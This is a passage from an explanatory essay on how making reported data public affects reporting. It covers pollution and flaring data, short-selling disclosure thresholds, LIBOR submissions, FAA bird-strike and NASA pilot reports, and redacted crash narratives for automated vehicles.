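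The agency told Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication, that the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment". Tomar's results suggest otherwise, at least for emissions in the first two years after publication. The coverage lapsed because the publisher ended it, not because factories falsified or withheld data. The US embassies' air-quality feed ended in a similar way.

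A repeal would provide another test of how publishing emissions data affects emissions. Power plants file fuel data with the Department of Energy under separate rules, so researchers could see whether the plants that cut emissions after 2012 start emitting more once the EPA's map goes out of date. Several states are expanding their own reporting, so sites whose emissions remain public there could serve as a comparison group. For most other industries, the repeal would end the best record of emissions.

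### Flares that satellites can see

Oil fields are easier to check from outside, because some of their waste is visible from space. Oil often comes up mixed with natural gas, and where there is no pipeline to take the gas away, operators burn it. This burning, called flaring, turns most of the methane into carbon dioxide, which warms the climate much less. In its annual tally, the World Bank put global flaring in 2024 at 151 billion cubic metres.

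That tally comes from infrared sensors called VIIRS on American weather satellites, which pass over every part of the Earth each night. Christopher Elvidge and colleagues developed a method that estimates a bright spot's temperature and size from its intensity at several infrared wavelengths. Gas flares burn much hotter than wildfires, so the method can usually distinguish them. The researchers used figures reported by governments to calibrate the conversion from heat to gas volume, so the satellite data are better for showing where flaring rose or fell than for proving that all the reported totals are too low.

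Still, large discrepancies are hard to dismiss. In 2019 the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, reported that satellites had detected about twice as much flaring in the Permian Basin of Texas as operators had declared to the state. An operator that understates its flaring can now expect outsiders to notice. In the model of reporting set out earlier, this is a form of stronger checking.

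It is unclear whether operators then flared less because of the publicity. American flaring fell by about a third from 2019 to 2020, but a pipeline that opened in September 2019 was carrying gas out of the Permian, and oil production dropped during the pandemic. A convincing test would compare fields that gained similar pipelines but received different amounts of public attention.

### Enclosed burners

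Operators can also make a flare disappear from the satellite record without burning less gas. An ordinary flare burns in the open at the top of a pipe, while an enclosed burner keeps the flame near the bottom of a tall, insulated steel cylinder and releases hot exhaust from the top. The cylinder hides the flame from a satellite viewing it at an angle, and the exhaust gives off much less of the infrared light the method relies on. If an operator replaced every open flare with an enclosed burner, the published figure for the field could fall to almost nothing while the field burned the same amount of gas.

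Operators and manufacturers give other reasons for the equipment. It spares neighbours the light, noise and heat of an open flame, and its walls shelter the flame from wind, which helps the gas burn completely. Inspectors can also sample the exhaust as it leaves the stack, which is difficult with an open flame. Some regulators want enclosed burners for these reasons, and Colorado requires them at many oil and gas sites. Critics doubt that enclosed burners are an improvement, and Tim Doty, a former Texas environmental regulator, told the *Guardian* in 2024 that enclosed flaring is still flaring.

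The operators' case has some support, because open flares destroy less methane than regulators assumed. Genevieve Plant and colleagues flew through flare plumes over three American oil regions and reported in 2022 that the flares destroyed about 91% of the methane, compared with the usual assumption of 98%. Part of the shortfall came from flares that had gone out. Their result does not show that enclosed burners do better in daily use, where a neglected burner can go out unseen.

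Companies' motives for installing enclosed burners are hard to infer from their behaviour, as with fishing boats that switch off their transponders. If concealment were the motive, companies would be expected to install the burners soon after satellite tallies name their fields, even where no rule requires them and nobody lives nearby. If installation instead followed local rules and complaints, that would fit the operators' account. Either way, the satellite tally loses the same coverage, so anyone using it also needs a count of enclosed burners.

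### What methane sensors add

Newer satellites detect unburned gas instead of flames. Methane absorbs sunlight at particular infrared wavelengths, so a sensor can estimate how much is in the air from how dim the sunlight reflected off the ground is at those wavelengths. TROPOMI, on a European satellite launched in 2017, covers the whole planet daily, but each pixel is several kilometres wide and it reliably detects only the largest leaks, of many tonnes an hour. Satellites run by the company GHGSat, and Tanager-1, launched in 2024 for the non-profit Carbon Mapper, can trace leaks of around 100 kilograms an hour to a single site, but only if they are pointed at the site under clear skies while it is leaking.

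These sensors can detect an enclosed burner that has gone out, because it releases methane. They generally miss a working burner, because its carbon dioxide is hard to distinguish from the large amount already in the air. Finer infrared images from satellites such as Landsat can reveal smaller open flares than the nightly sensors do, but these satellites pass over less often. To measure all the gas that a field burns, an inspector would still need company records of how much gas the company produced and sold.

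In 2018 Ramón Alvarez and colleagues estimated, mainly from ground and aircraft measurements, that the American oil and gas industry leaked about 60% more methane than the EPA's national inventory implied. Much of the gap came from malfunctions not captured by standard emission rates, so it could arise even if every company reported honestly.

The United Nations Environment Programme's methane alert system could help researchers isolate the effect of publicity. When satellites find a large plume, the programme notifies the government and, where possible, the operator, then publishes the detection weeks later. It reported in October 2025 that the share of alerts receiving a response had risen from 1% to 12% in a year. Repairs made before publication would be a response to the private warning or the prospect of exposure, and repairs made soon afterwards would point to an effect of publication.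 However, many plumes last only a few hours because they come from maintenance or a brief fault, so researchers would need to compare them with similar leaks that triggered no alert to know how many would have stopped anyway.

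## Short-selling positions and bank borrowing rates

Pollution researchers can rarely compare what a company tells its regulator in confidence with what it tells the public. Two financial cases come closer to allowing that comparison. European investors who bet on a fall in a company's share price must report their larger bets to a regulator, which publishes only the largest. The figures that banks supplied for LIBOR, once the world's main interest-rate benchmark, were published the same day until 2013 and after a three-month delay from then on. The regulator or administrator collected the figures whether or not it published them, so avoiding publication is a response to publicity rather than to monitoring.

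### Two thresholds for short sellers

In short selling, an investor who expects a share price to fall borrows shares for a fee, sells them, and later buys the same number back to return to the lender. If the price has fallen, the investor keeps the difference, less the fee. Short sellers often have bad news about a company before others do, and their selling helps the price reflect that news.

EU rules that took effect in November 2012 require investors to report their net short positions, meaning the number of shares sold short minus any shares held. Derivatives count on both sides, so an investor can't avoid the rule by switching from shares to options. At first, investors had to tell the national regulator by the next trading day when their position reached 0.2% of the company's issued shares, and again at every further 0.1%. At 0.5%, the investor's name, the company and the size of the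 position became public. Regulators later lowered the private threshold to 0.1%, according to ESMA (2022), the EU's securities markets regulator, but left the public one at 0.5%.

The public record of a short position therefore starts only once the position reaches 0.5%. When the hedge fund company Marshall Wace shorted the German airline Lufthansa in the autumn of 2015, its position first appeared publicly on 29 October, at 0.59%. The company reported 0.61% on 2 November and 0.71% on 5 November. Only the regulator could have seen any earlier notices of positions between 0.2% and 0.5%.

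### Stopping just below 0.5%

*Flying under the radar* (Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic, 2021) uses confidential notices obtained from Germany's regulator to study short positions on both sides of the public threshold. The data, described in detail in the 2016 draft, run from November 2012 to March 2015. About 79% of the daily observations were of positions below 0.5%, so the public saw roughly a fifth of them.

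A chart of all the positions together shows no obvious cluster below 0.5%, so the researchers separated positions that were at their highest level so far from those that had once been larger. A fund whose position has fallen from 0.6% to 0.4% has already been disclosed publicly and has little left to hide, while a fund that has reached 0.4% for the first time can still keep its position secret. Among positions at their highest level so far, 17.0% were between 0.40% and 0.49%, compared with 8.6% of those that had once been larger.

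These first-time positions also behaved differently just below the threshold:

| Size of position, at its highest so far | Chance that the next change is an increase | Average time at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30–0.39% | 42.3% | 21.3 trading days |
| 0.40–0.49% | 33.8% | 26.0 trading days |
| 0.50–0.59% | 51.4% | 16.7 trading days |

Funds might have stopped just below the threshold for some other reason, such as a shortage of shares to borrow. Jank and colleagues checked this by comparing different funds short in the same company on the same day, and the same fund's positions in different companies on the same day. Funds were still less likely to increase positions that were just below the threshold. The pattern also extends beyond Germany. The Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA study shows impact of short-selling disclosure on investor behaviour* (2018) describes an analysis of 210,341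 positions across the EU in which investors again seemed to avoid crossing the threshold.

Unlike the bunching of Chinese pollution readings near a limit, this bunching required no falsification, because the funds sold fewer shares.

Suppose a company has 200 million shares priced at €50, and a fund correctly expects the price to fall to €45. The fund would like to short 0.7% of the company, or 1.4 million shares, which would earn €7 million before fees. If it stops at 0.49%, or 980,000 shares, to avoid publication, it earns €4.9 million, which is €2.1 million less. If publication would cost any fund €1 million, because rivals would learn something about its methods, this fund should cross the 0.5% threshold. A fund that wanted only 0.55% would gain just €0.6 million by crossing, so it should stop at 0.49%. So should every fund whose ideal position is between 0.5% and 0.59%, which would produce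 a cluster of positions below the threshold and a gap just above it.

The example assumes that funds weigh each position separately, and the German evidence suggests that many don't. The largest position ever reported was between 0.40% and 0.49% for 16.1% of short sellers, and between 0.50% and 0.59% for 5.4%. Jank and colleagues also tested whether funds that crossed the threshold moved straight to much larger positions, and found that they did not. Funds that had never published a short position were unlikely to start, which looks more like a standing policy than a calculation made for each position.

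### Why funds stay hidden

Short sellers have reasons to fear publicity. If other investors rush to short the same company, the lender is more likely to raise the fee or demand the borrowed shares back. Rivals can also buy the shares to push the price up and force the short seller to buy them back at a loss, which traders call a short squeeze. If these fears drove funds to hide their positions, funds should do so most when a company's shares are hard to borrow or trade, but Jank and colleagues found no such pattern.

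They did find that funds absent from other public ownership records were especially reluctant to cross the threshold. On an average day, a fund had about a 2% chance of increasing its position, and just below the threshold, being absent from those records lowered that chance by 1.6 percentage points. These secretive funds also seemed to be better informed. The shares they shorted did worse than the market by about 0.05% a day, while the small positions of funds that had published elsewhere showed no statistically significant advantage.

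The 2021 article concludes that these funds were protecting profitable strategies from competitors who might work out how they chose their targets. The 2016 draft gave more weight to another possibility, that companies would stop meeting funds known to be betting against them. Either motive could explain why a fund hides everything as a matter of policy, and the notices don't record motives. The tests are stronger evidence against fear of squeezes than for either alternative. They provide little evidence about banks, which made up only 2% of the observations.

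Hiding also harms other investors. If a well-informed fund stops selling at 0.49%, the price reflects its bad news more slowly, and anyone who buys in the meantime pays too much. When at least one fund that never crossed the threshold held a position just below it, the shares did about 1% a month worse than expected. There was no significant shortfall when funds' positions peaked at other sizes, or when the same secretive funds held smaller positions. The researchers could identify these funds only from their behaviour over the whole period, which might bias the estimate, but the comparison positions were selected in the same way. The sample is also narrow, with an average of 32 German companies a day.

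### A regulator's mistake

On the evening of 24 January 2017, the Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) accidentally posted its register of short positions online, including the confidential ones, where it stayed until the next morning. Galema and Gerritsen, in *The effect of the accidental disclosure of confidential short sales positions*, count 14,678 notices in the register, 10,155 of them confidential. According to BloombergQuint's *Short Sellers May Not Make Money When Markets Know Their Trades* (2018), the register included positions held by the investor George Soros.

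Nobody had expected the leak, so funds could not have adjusted in advance, and the AFM had not changed its data collection. On the day after the register went online, the 46 affected companies' shares rose by about 0.5% more than expected, and the cost of borrowing the shares fell slightly. Galema and Gerritsen interpret this as a sign that short sellers were buying shares back or that fewer investors wanted to short them. If other investors had copied the newly revealed short positions, prices should have fallen.

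The rise in prices was only marginally significant, and the researchers had no record of positions after the leak, so they could not see whether funds reduced them. Still, the rise suggests that publicity reduces short selling even by funds whose positions were never near 0.5%.

The registers can also be wrong, because funds calculate their own positions. The AFM fined Arrowstreet, an American investment firm, after a calculation error led it to understate its positions in two companies 101 times. In 85 of those cases the public record was wrong as well.

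### The case for naming short sellers

Companies want to know who is betting against them so that they can respond to the criticism. Britain's IR Society, which represents the staff who deal with companies' shareholders, objected for this reason when the government decided to stop publishing short sellers' names. In HM Treasury's *Short Selling Regulation Review* (2023), some firms also reported using the published positions to manage their own risks. Publishing names makes it harder for a fund to spread a damaging rumour about a company while hiding that it would profit. Nasdaq, the American stock exchange, warned that investors could use secret short selling to drive prices down.

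The published positions also seem to be informative. In *Revealing shorts*, Jones, Reed and Waller (2014) studied 12 European countries that introduced disclosure rules on five different dates. Short selling fell, but so did the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for shares, perhaps because dealers worried less about trading against someone better informed. A later abstract of the paper reports that prices became less informative overall. Over the 90 days after a disclosure, shares did 5.23% worse than expected and did not rebound, as they might have if short sellers had pushed them down artificially.

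Opponents of named disclosure argue that it encourages herding, in which investors copy a published position instead of forming their own view. Lunde, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Market Impact of Short Sale Position Disclosures*, estimated that a disclosure within the past four days raised the probability of another in the same company by about 12 percentage points. The Managed Funds Association, a hedge fund lobby group that opposes named disclosure, commissioned the study from the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, but Jones and colleagues also found that disclosures tend to follow one another. They found no subsequent rise in total short selling, so some later disclosures may have come from funds that were already short and cared less about crossing the 0.5% disclosure threshold once another name was public.

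Lunde and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that funds were reacting to the same bad news. In Danish data, total short selling responded more than twice as strongly to changes in published positions as to changes in confidential ones. Nobody outside the regulator could have copied the confidential positions, so something other than copying must explain the response to them, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not fully control for bad news.

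### Publishing totals instead of names

Britain inherited the EU's rule but has now stopped publishing short sellers' names. Since 13 July 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, has instead published one anonymous total for each company, which adds up all short positions of at least 0.2%, according to its policy statement *PS26/5*. The Managed Funds Association (MFA, 2025) strongly supported the change.

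Totals omit the names but cover more short selling by volume, because they include the positions between 0.2% and 0.5% that the old list left out. If only one fund is short in a company, the total reveals the exact size of its position, though rivals still have to guess which fund it is. In 2022, ESMA recommended that the EU keep publishing the names of holders with positions above 0.5% and add totals at least every two weeks.

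Publishing total short positions without naming the short sellers may preserve much of the benefit to prices. The investment writer Larry Swedroe describes research by Bige Kahraman that found prices became about 7% more efficient on average, by her measure, after a change made American companies' total short positions public more often. The research concerns more frequent totals, so it can't show what investors lose without short sellers' names.

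The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a similar plan in October 2023. Large investment managers would report their short positions to the SEC confidentially each month, and the SEC would publish combined figures within four weeks of the month's end. In August 2025 a federal appeals court sent the rule back because the SEC had not properly assessed the combined economic effects of this rule and a related one. According to Morgan Lewis' *Short Sale Reporting on Form SHO Compliance Date Further Extended to 2028* (2025), managers now have until 2 January 2028 to comply.

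Britain's change could provide a better test than the Dutch leak. Funds still report positions to the FCA from 0.2%, but reaching 0.5% no longer makes their names public. If fear of publicity caused funds to cluster just below 0.5%, the cluster should disappear from the FCA's confidential records but persist in countries that still publish names. Total short selling might also rise, but that would be harder to attribute to the end of naming because the FCA relaxed its filing deadline and simplified other rules on the same day.

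### How banks set LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Lenders used it to set the interest on mortgages and company loans, and traders used it to settle derivatives. The Wheatley Review, a 2012 report for the British government, put the value of contracts tied to it at $300 trillion or more.

LIBOR was calculated from rates submitted each working day by staff at a panel of banks. They submitted the interest rate at which they believed their own bank could borrow, for various periods and currencies, whether or not it had borrowed that day. In 2008 the US dollar panel had 16 banks. The administrator, a trade body called the British Bankers' Association, discarded the four highest and four lowest rates and averaged the remaining eight. This limited the effect of one or two extreme submissions, but if every bank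 understated its rate by 0.2 percentage points, LIBOR would be 0.2 points too low.

The association published each bank's submission along with the average, so outsiders could check them for oddities. In normal times the figures differed little. In August 2007 banks became afraid to lend to one another for more than a few days, and a high submission began to look like an admission that lenders distrusted the bank, which could frighten more of them away. There were few real loans to compare the submissions against, so a bank that understated its borrowing costs was unlikely to be caught. The reporting model set out earlier predicts the most shading when publicity is harsh and checking is weak, as it was here.

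### Understating costs in 2008

The clearest evidence that publicity caused banks to understate their costs comes from Barclays. In September 2007 journalists noticed that its LIBOR submissions were higher than those of other banks and asked whether it was in trouble. Britain's Financial Services Authority found in 2012 that managers had responded by telling staff to submit lower figures so that Barclays would not stand out. Barclays paid about £290 million to British and American authorities. In April 2008 a Barclays employee told an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in a telephone call the Fed later released, that the bank was not posting "an honest LIBOR" because doing so would attract unwanted attention.

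Barclays' traders had a second motive, which did not depend on publicity. They held derivatives whose value depended on LIBOR, and from 2005 they asked the staff who submitted the bank's figures to nudge the rate up or down. In a 2010 paper, Connan Snider and Thomas Youle found signs of this motive across the dollar panel. A bank that wants to lower the average gains nothing by going below the fourth-lowest submission, because the administrator will discard its figure. Submissions clustered around that cut-off, as they would if banks were trying to move the rate. A bank concerned only about its reputation has less reason to submit a figure near the cut-off.

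Estimates differ on how far LIBOR was too low. In May 2008 *The Wall Street Journal* compared banks' submissions with the cost of insuring their debt against default. The largest gap was at Citigroup, whose submissions were 0.87 percentage points below the rate implied by insurance prices. Those prices also reflect fear and thin trading. The British Bankers' Association defended its rate. Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues found some anomalous submissions but concluded in 2012 that the evidence did not fit material manipulation of the one-month dollar rate.

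In a 2012 study, Dennis Kuo, David Skeie and James Vickery compared LIBOR with other measures of bank borrowing costs, including banks' private bids for Federal Reserve loans, which resemble confidential reports. LIBOR moved with these measures during the crisis but tended to be lower. The Federal Reserve's loans required collateral, so banks should have been willing to pay less for them than for the unsecured loans that LIBOR described. Kuo and his colleagues cautioned that misreporting was only one possible explanation. Banks' bids for emergency cash may also not reflect their ordinary borrowing costs.

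LIBOR also rose after doubts about its accuracy became public. *The Wall Street Journal* reported bankers' suspicions on 16 April 2008, and the British Bankers' Association threatened to expel any bank that submitted false figures. The three-month dollar rate rose by about 0.17 percentage points over the next two days, a large increase given that no comparable shock hit the banks in that period. Publicity about the banks' honesty seems to have raised their submissions, at least briefly, after publicity about their health had lowered them.

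### Three months' delay

The Wheatley Review recommended publishing each bank's Libor submissions after three months instead of on the same day. The average would still appear daily, so borrowers and traders would have the rate they needed, and outsiders could still examine the individual figures later. By then a high submission would be outdated evidence of a bank's health. The delay would also make it harder for banks to adjust their figures to one another's. The change took effect in July 2013.

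No one can tell how well the delay worked, because so much else changed around the same time. Britain had made it a crime that April to mislead people in order to influence LIBOR, and its regulator had begun supervising the submissions. The administrator also dropped the currencies and periods in which banks rarely borrowed, which cut the number of daily rates from 150 to 35. Banks had seen Barclays punished, and markets were calm, so a high submission carried less stigma than in 2008. If the administrator had delayed publication in some currencies a year before others, researchers could have compared the two groups.

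The start of the Covid-19 pandemic was the closest thing to a test of the publication delay. Three-month dollar Libor roughly doubled in the second half of March 2020, from about 0.75% to 1.45%, so the panel banks were at least willing to report a sharp rise. But banks were much stronger than in 2008, and new rules required them to base their submissions on real transactions wherever possible. Those changes could explain their willingness to report the rise just as well as the delay could.

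A longer delay before publication could also suit short sellers, because a fund could finish building its position before rivals saw it. The delay would do less to protect a method that a fund uses repeatedly, just as it would do less to protect fishing grounds that are good every year.

Regulators eventually replaced LIBOR with rates calculated from completed overnight loans, so banks no longer have to estimate their own borrowing costs. The dollar panel made its last submissions in June 2023, so delayed publication was never tested in a crisis on the scale of 2008.

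## Accident reports from airports and automated vehicles

Regulators sometimes keep safety data secret because they expect people to stop reporting once outsiders can read the reports. In 2009 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, predicted this would happen with its records of aircraft hitting birds, which pilots, airlines and airports had supplied voluntarily. It then published the records anyway, so the prediction can be checked.

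### The FAA's case for secrecy

On 15 January 2009, a flock of geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, and its captain landed it on the Hudson River. The Associated Press asked the FAA for its database of bird strikes. Officials promised on 18 February to hand it over within days, according to HeraldNet's *FAA tries to keep bird strikes secret*, but a month later the agency proposed to keep the data secret.

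American law lets the FAA withhold safety information that people submit voluntarily if the agency finds, among other things, that disclosure would discourage them from providing it. In *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009), the agency said that annual wildlife strike reports had risen from 1,759 in 1990 to 7,666 in 2007, and that it had assured the people sending them that the public would not see them. It feared that raw data would give a false picture of individual airports. Some airports report more thoroughly than others, and some have more birds nearby, so an airport that reported carefully could look more dangerous than one that did not. An airport that looked bad in such a comparison could improve its figure by reporting less.

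The growth in reports was weak evidence for keeping the data secret. The FAA itself attributed it to greater awareness, more flights and larger populations of hazardous birds. Parts of the database had also been public since 1990, according to AviationPros' *FAA Bird Strike Database Will Be Available to Public On Friday* (2009).

The FAA thought that outsiders would compare airports badly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, objected that secrecy would make valid comparisons impossible for anyone outside the FAA, as Nolan Law Group's *Proposal To Keep Data On Bird Strikes Secret Rebuffed* (2020) recounts.

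The FAA dropped its proposal to make bird-strike data secret in *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program; National Wildlife Aircraft Hazard Database* (2009), acknowledging that most of the 47 public comments opposed it. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FAA drops plan to make bird-strike data secret*, transportation secretary Ray LaHood put the share in favour of access at "99.9 percent", though a single dissenting comment among the 47 would have brought it below 98 percent. On 24 April the agency put the database online, except for personal details such as phone numbers.

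### Did reporting fall?

Richard Dolbeer, a wildlife biologist who has studied the database for the government, estimated that the share of wildlife strikes reported rose from 42% in 2004–2008 to 47% in 2009–2013, according to AviationPros' *Wildlife Strike Reporting Continues to Increase*. For the same number of strikes, that would produce about 12% more reports. The number of reports reached 11,399 in 2013 and, according to the US government's *Annual Wildlife Strike Report*, a record 17,228 in 2019.

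Publication did not necessarily cause the rise, since Dolbeer estimated that most of the improvement in reporting came before it. On the day the FAA released the data, it estimated that people reported only 20% of strikes, as Scientific American's *Damaging* noted. That figure seems to have come from research in the 1990s, so comparing it with Dolbeer's 47% probably doesn't show that reporting more than doubled after publication. The number of reports grew by about 9% a year from 1990 to 2007 and about 7% a year from 2007 to 2019. The slowdown could be a faint sign that publication discouraged reporting, though growth rates also tend to fall as the starting number gets larger.

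Concealment is more likely to show up in strikes that damage the aircraft, since these are the most likely to embarrass an airport. AIN (2015), an aviation news outlet, reported that damaging strikes rose from 340 in 1990 to a peak of 764 in 2000, then fell by 21% to 605 in 2013. The fall probably reflects fewer damaging strikes rather than less reporting of them. It began nine years before the data were published, airports spent those years driving birds away from their runways, and damage is hard to hide because it leads to repair bills and delayed flights. Over the same period, people probably became more willing to report minor strikes, such as those that leave only a smear on the windscreen.

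Several other things encouraged reporting at about the same time. The Hudson River landing, three months before publication, made bird strikes famous. Dolbeer credited the FAA's continuing work with airports and airlines, and the agency had already mentioned better reporting technology. Publication could have discouraged some reports while these influences added more reports than were lost. The figures therefore rule out the collapse that the FAA feared, but not a small deterrent effect. A better test would compare airports that newspapers named in April 2009 as having the most strikes with similar airports that the newspapers did not name.

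Airports also risked little by reporting strikes. Reporting brings no penalty, hitting a bird is seldom anybody's fault, and the reports help airports get money for wildlife control. In terms of the reporting model set out earlier, a high figure did airports little harm, while not reporting meant losing that help with funding.

According to AIN, Dolbeer concluded that the FAA did not need to make reporting compulsory because it had enough reports to follow national trends. His conclusion does not apply to comparisons between airports. If one airport reports 80% of its strikes and another reports 30%, a ranking of the two is worthless, even though the national trend can still be sound.

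### Confidential reports to NASA

Pilots who report their own mistakes have much more to lose. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

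In 1975 the FAA set up a programme to collect reports of near misses, and it promised not to punish those who sent them. Pilots and air traffic controllers were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the programme. It is now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot who files a report with NASA puts contact details on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions, then they send it back and keep no copy. They remove names and other identifying details from the account before adding it to a database that anyone can search. FAA rules forbid the FAA to use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern an accident or a crime.

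If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it will normally impose no fine or suspension on a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must not have committed another in the previous five years.

Pilots' organisations regard these protections as essential, and the failure of the FAA's own programme supports their view. But that failure does not show which protection matters, because reporters receive anonymity and leniency together. Anonymity protects pilots from employers, newspapers and the FAA, while leniency protects them only from the FAA. Many pilots file reports mainly for leniency, and some of them might still do so if NASA published their names.

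The FAA's 2009 proposal would have kept bird-strike records from the public, whereas NASA publishes reports without identifying the people involved. Other crews can learn from a confused descent without knowing who made it, but passengers cannot use the database to compare airlines. Researchers cannot use it to calculate how often a mistake happens either, because nobody knows how many pilots did not report it. Airports could not have had the same protection for bird strikes, because the location is much of what makes a record useful.

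### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Carmakers' crash reports are not anonymous either, and they are compulsory. Automated vehicles are one of the few forms of AI in everyday use with years of public accident records, while incident reporting for AI models is much newer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began requiring crash reports in June 2021 through a Standing General Order.

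The order covers two kinds of technology. Driver assistance, or Level 2 on the standard engineering scale, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system, at Levels 3 to 5, does all the driving itself, at least in some conditions. The makers of both must report a serious crash if the technology was switched on, or the driver had tried to switch it on, at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whether or not the technology caused the crash.

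NHTSA relaxed the rules in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the worst crashes, up from one, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The five-day deadline applies if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, if an air bag inflates, or if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A crash whose only consequence is that a vehicle needs a tow now counts only for automated driving systems. Makers of those systems must also report most lesser crashes involving property damage each month. A company that fails to report properly risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

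Before the amendment, a tow was enough to make a driver-assistance crash reportable, so those reports could fall after June 2025 even if cars were no safer.

The figures are also a poor basis for ranking companies. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), companies differ in how much they know about their own crashes, several reports can describe the same crash, and NHTSA does not collect the number of miles driven. A company that drove ten times as many miles as another would have about ten times the crashes if its cars were equally safe. NHTSA also found that some companies had filed driver-assistance crashes under automated driving, and vice versa.

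### Redacted crash narratives

NHTSA publishes nearly everything on the form. A company can claim confidentiality only for the software version, whether the car was on a road and in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative (a written account of what happened). In the narrative, the company must put brackets around the specific words it wants to protect, and NHTSA has told companies to keep such claims narrow. NHTSA can reject a claim.

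The companies have used this right very differently. Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars and criticises Tesla's secrecy, compiled the driver assistance count below in its running investigation, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. The automated driving figures come from its *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

| Company | Technology | Narratives withheld from the public |
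|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Driver assistance | 99.9% |
| GM, Ford, Honda, Toyota | Driver assistance | Almost none |
| Tesla | Automated driving | All until May 2026, then none |
| Waymo, Zoox, Avride, May Mobility | Automated driving | None in full |

NHTSA receives the complete narrative in every case, so companies can only be redacting in response to publicity. Few of the earlier cases isolate the effect of publicity this clearly, because the confidential and public versions of a carmaker's form differ only in the words it chose to hide. Readers cannot tell from the redactions whether companies also write the confidential version more cautiously because they fear a leak or a lawsuit.

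Tesla told regulators that publishing its crash narratives would harm it financially, because competitors could use them to judge its progress. This concern is reasonable in principle, but it is harder to accept as a reason to redact nearly every narrative in full when rivals with similar technology publish theirs. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Congress in 2023 that the redactions seemed to go beyond confidential business information, according to Torque News. Consumer Reports (2026) argued to NHTSA that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to treat the details of a crash on a public road as confidential.

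The audience also had reason to suspect something worse, that the narratives would help injured people sue. Electrek accuses Tesla of releasing details when they favour the company, citing a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, where Tesla could point to a driver who had overridden the system. One example cannot establish a pattern of selective disclosure.

### What Tesla had been hiding

In May 2026 Tesla removed the redactions from its reports on the 17 crashes of its automated taxis in Austin, Texas, between July 2025 and March 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported the change. Anyone could then compare the details Tesla had withheld with the impression the redactions had given.

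Most of the 17 crashes were undramatic. In seven, another road user ran into a Tesla that was stationary or creeping forward at 2 mph. In another, a car reversed into a Tesla in a car park, and in another a dog ran in front of one. The automated system drove into something stationary in five cases, including a metal chain, a trailer hitch and an electricity pole, and in one case a punctured tyre touched a kerb. In the remaining two, the system got stuck and a remote human operator took control, then drove into a fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other.

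While the narratives were secret, readers could judge the taxis only by the number of crashes. In February, Fortune (2026) described the taxis as several times worse than human drivers and contrasted them with Waymo's much larger fleet. The narratives would have given Tesla a partial defence, though they do not refute such an estimate, because human drivers also have crashes that are someone else's fault.

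According to the unravelling argument, a subject should disclose hidden information that is better than its audience supposes. Tesla took nearly a year to do so. It may have thought that revealing the two crashes by remote operators would hurt it more than revealing the harmless ones would help, or it may have preferred a blanket policy to deciding about each crash, as many short sellers seem to. Publishing only the crashes caused by other drivers would also have made every remaining redaction look like an admission of fault.

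Tesla has not done the same for its driver-assistance crashes, which are far more numerous. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) still described the federal records as redacted.

Some of the hidden information can be recovered from the details that remain public. Each report still gives the city, the month, the model of car, its speed and the time of the crash. Electrek converted the time to the local time zone and looked in the local press for a fatal crash that matched every detail, checking that no other crash that month fitted. By October it had identified nine deaths that newspapers had covered without mentioning driver assistance. In one, near Lake Mary in Florida, a lorry hit a Tesla stopped in a motorway lane, and state troopers could not explain why the car was there. Tesla's report recorded that driver assistance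 had been engaged and that the car's speed was zero.

Police records and news stories provide a partial independent measurement. The match shows that the technology was on, but only the narrative or the car's own data could show whether it caused the crash.

### Crashes that companies never hear about

By Electrek's count, Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes. Tesla's customers probably drive the most miles with such systems, as Electrek acknowledges. Tesla also learns about crashes directly from data its cars send back.

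Other carmakers may not learn of a crash at all. The duty to report starts when a company receives notice of a crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, but the order does not require the company to look for crashes. Consumer Reports cites the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the programme to send back information about crashes. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when investigators telephoned.

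Ford publishes its crash narratives but may miss some crashes. Tesla probably detects a much larger share of its crashes through its cars' data connection, but its reports contain much less detail. Ranking carmakers by number of crashes would therefore penalise Tesla for its better detection. A ranking based on openness would favour Ford, even though it may not have heard about all of its crashes.

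Nothing in the Ford case suggests that NHTSA's publication of reports caused the gap. But publication gives carmakers one more reason not to build systems that find crashes. Consumer Reports proposes that any company technically able to monitor its cars should have a duty to identify and report their crashes. Such a company would then be in violation if it failed to learn of a crash.

### California's disengagement reports

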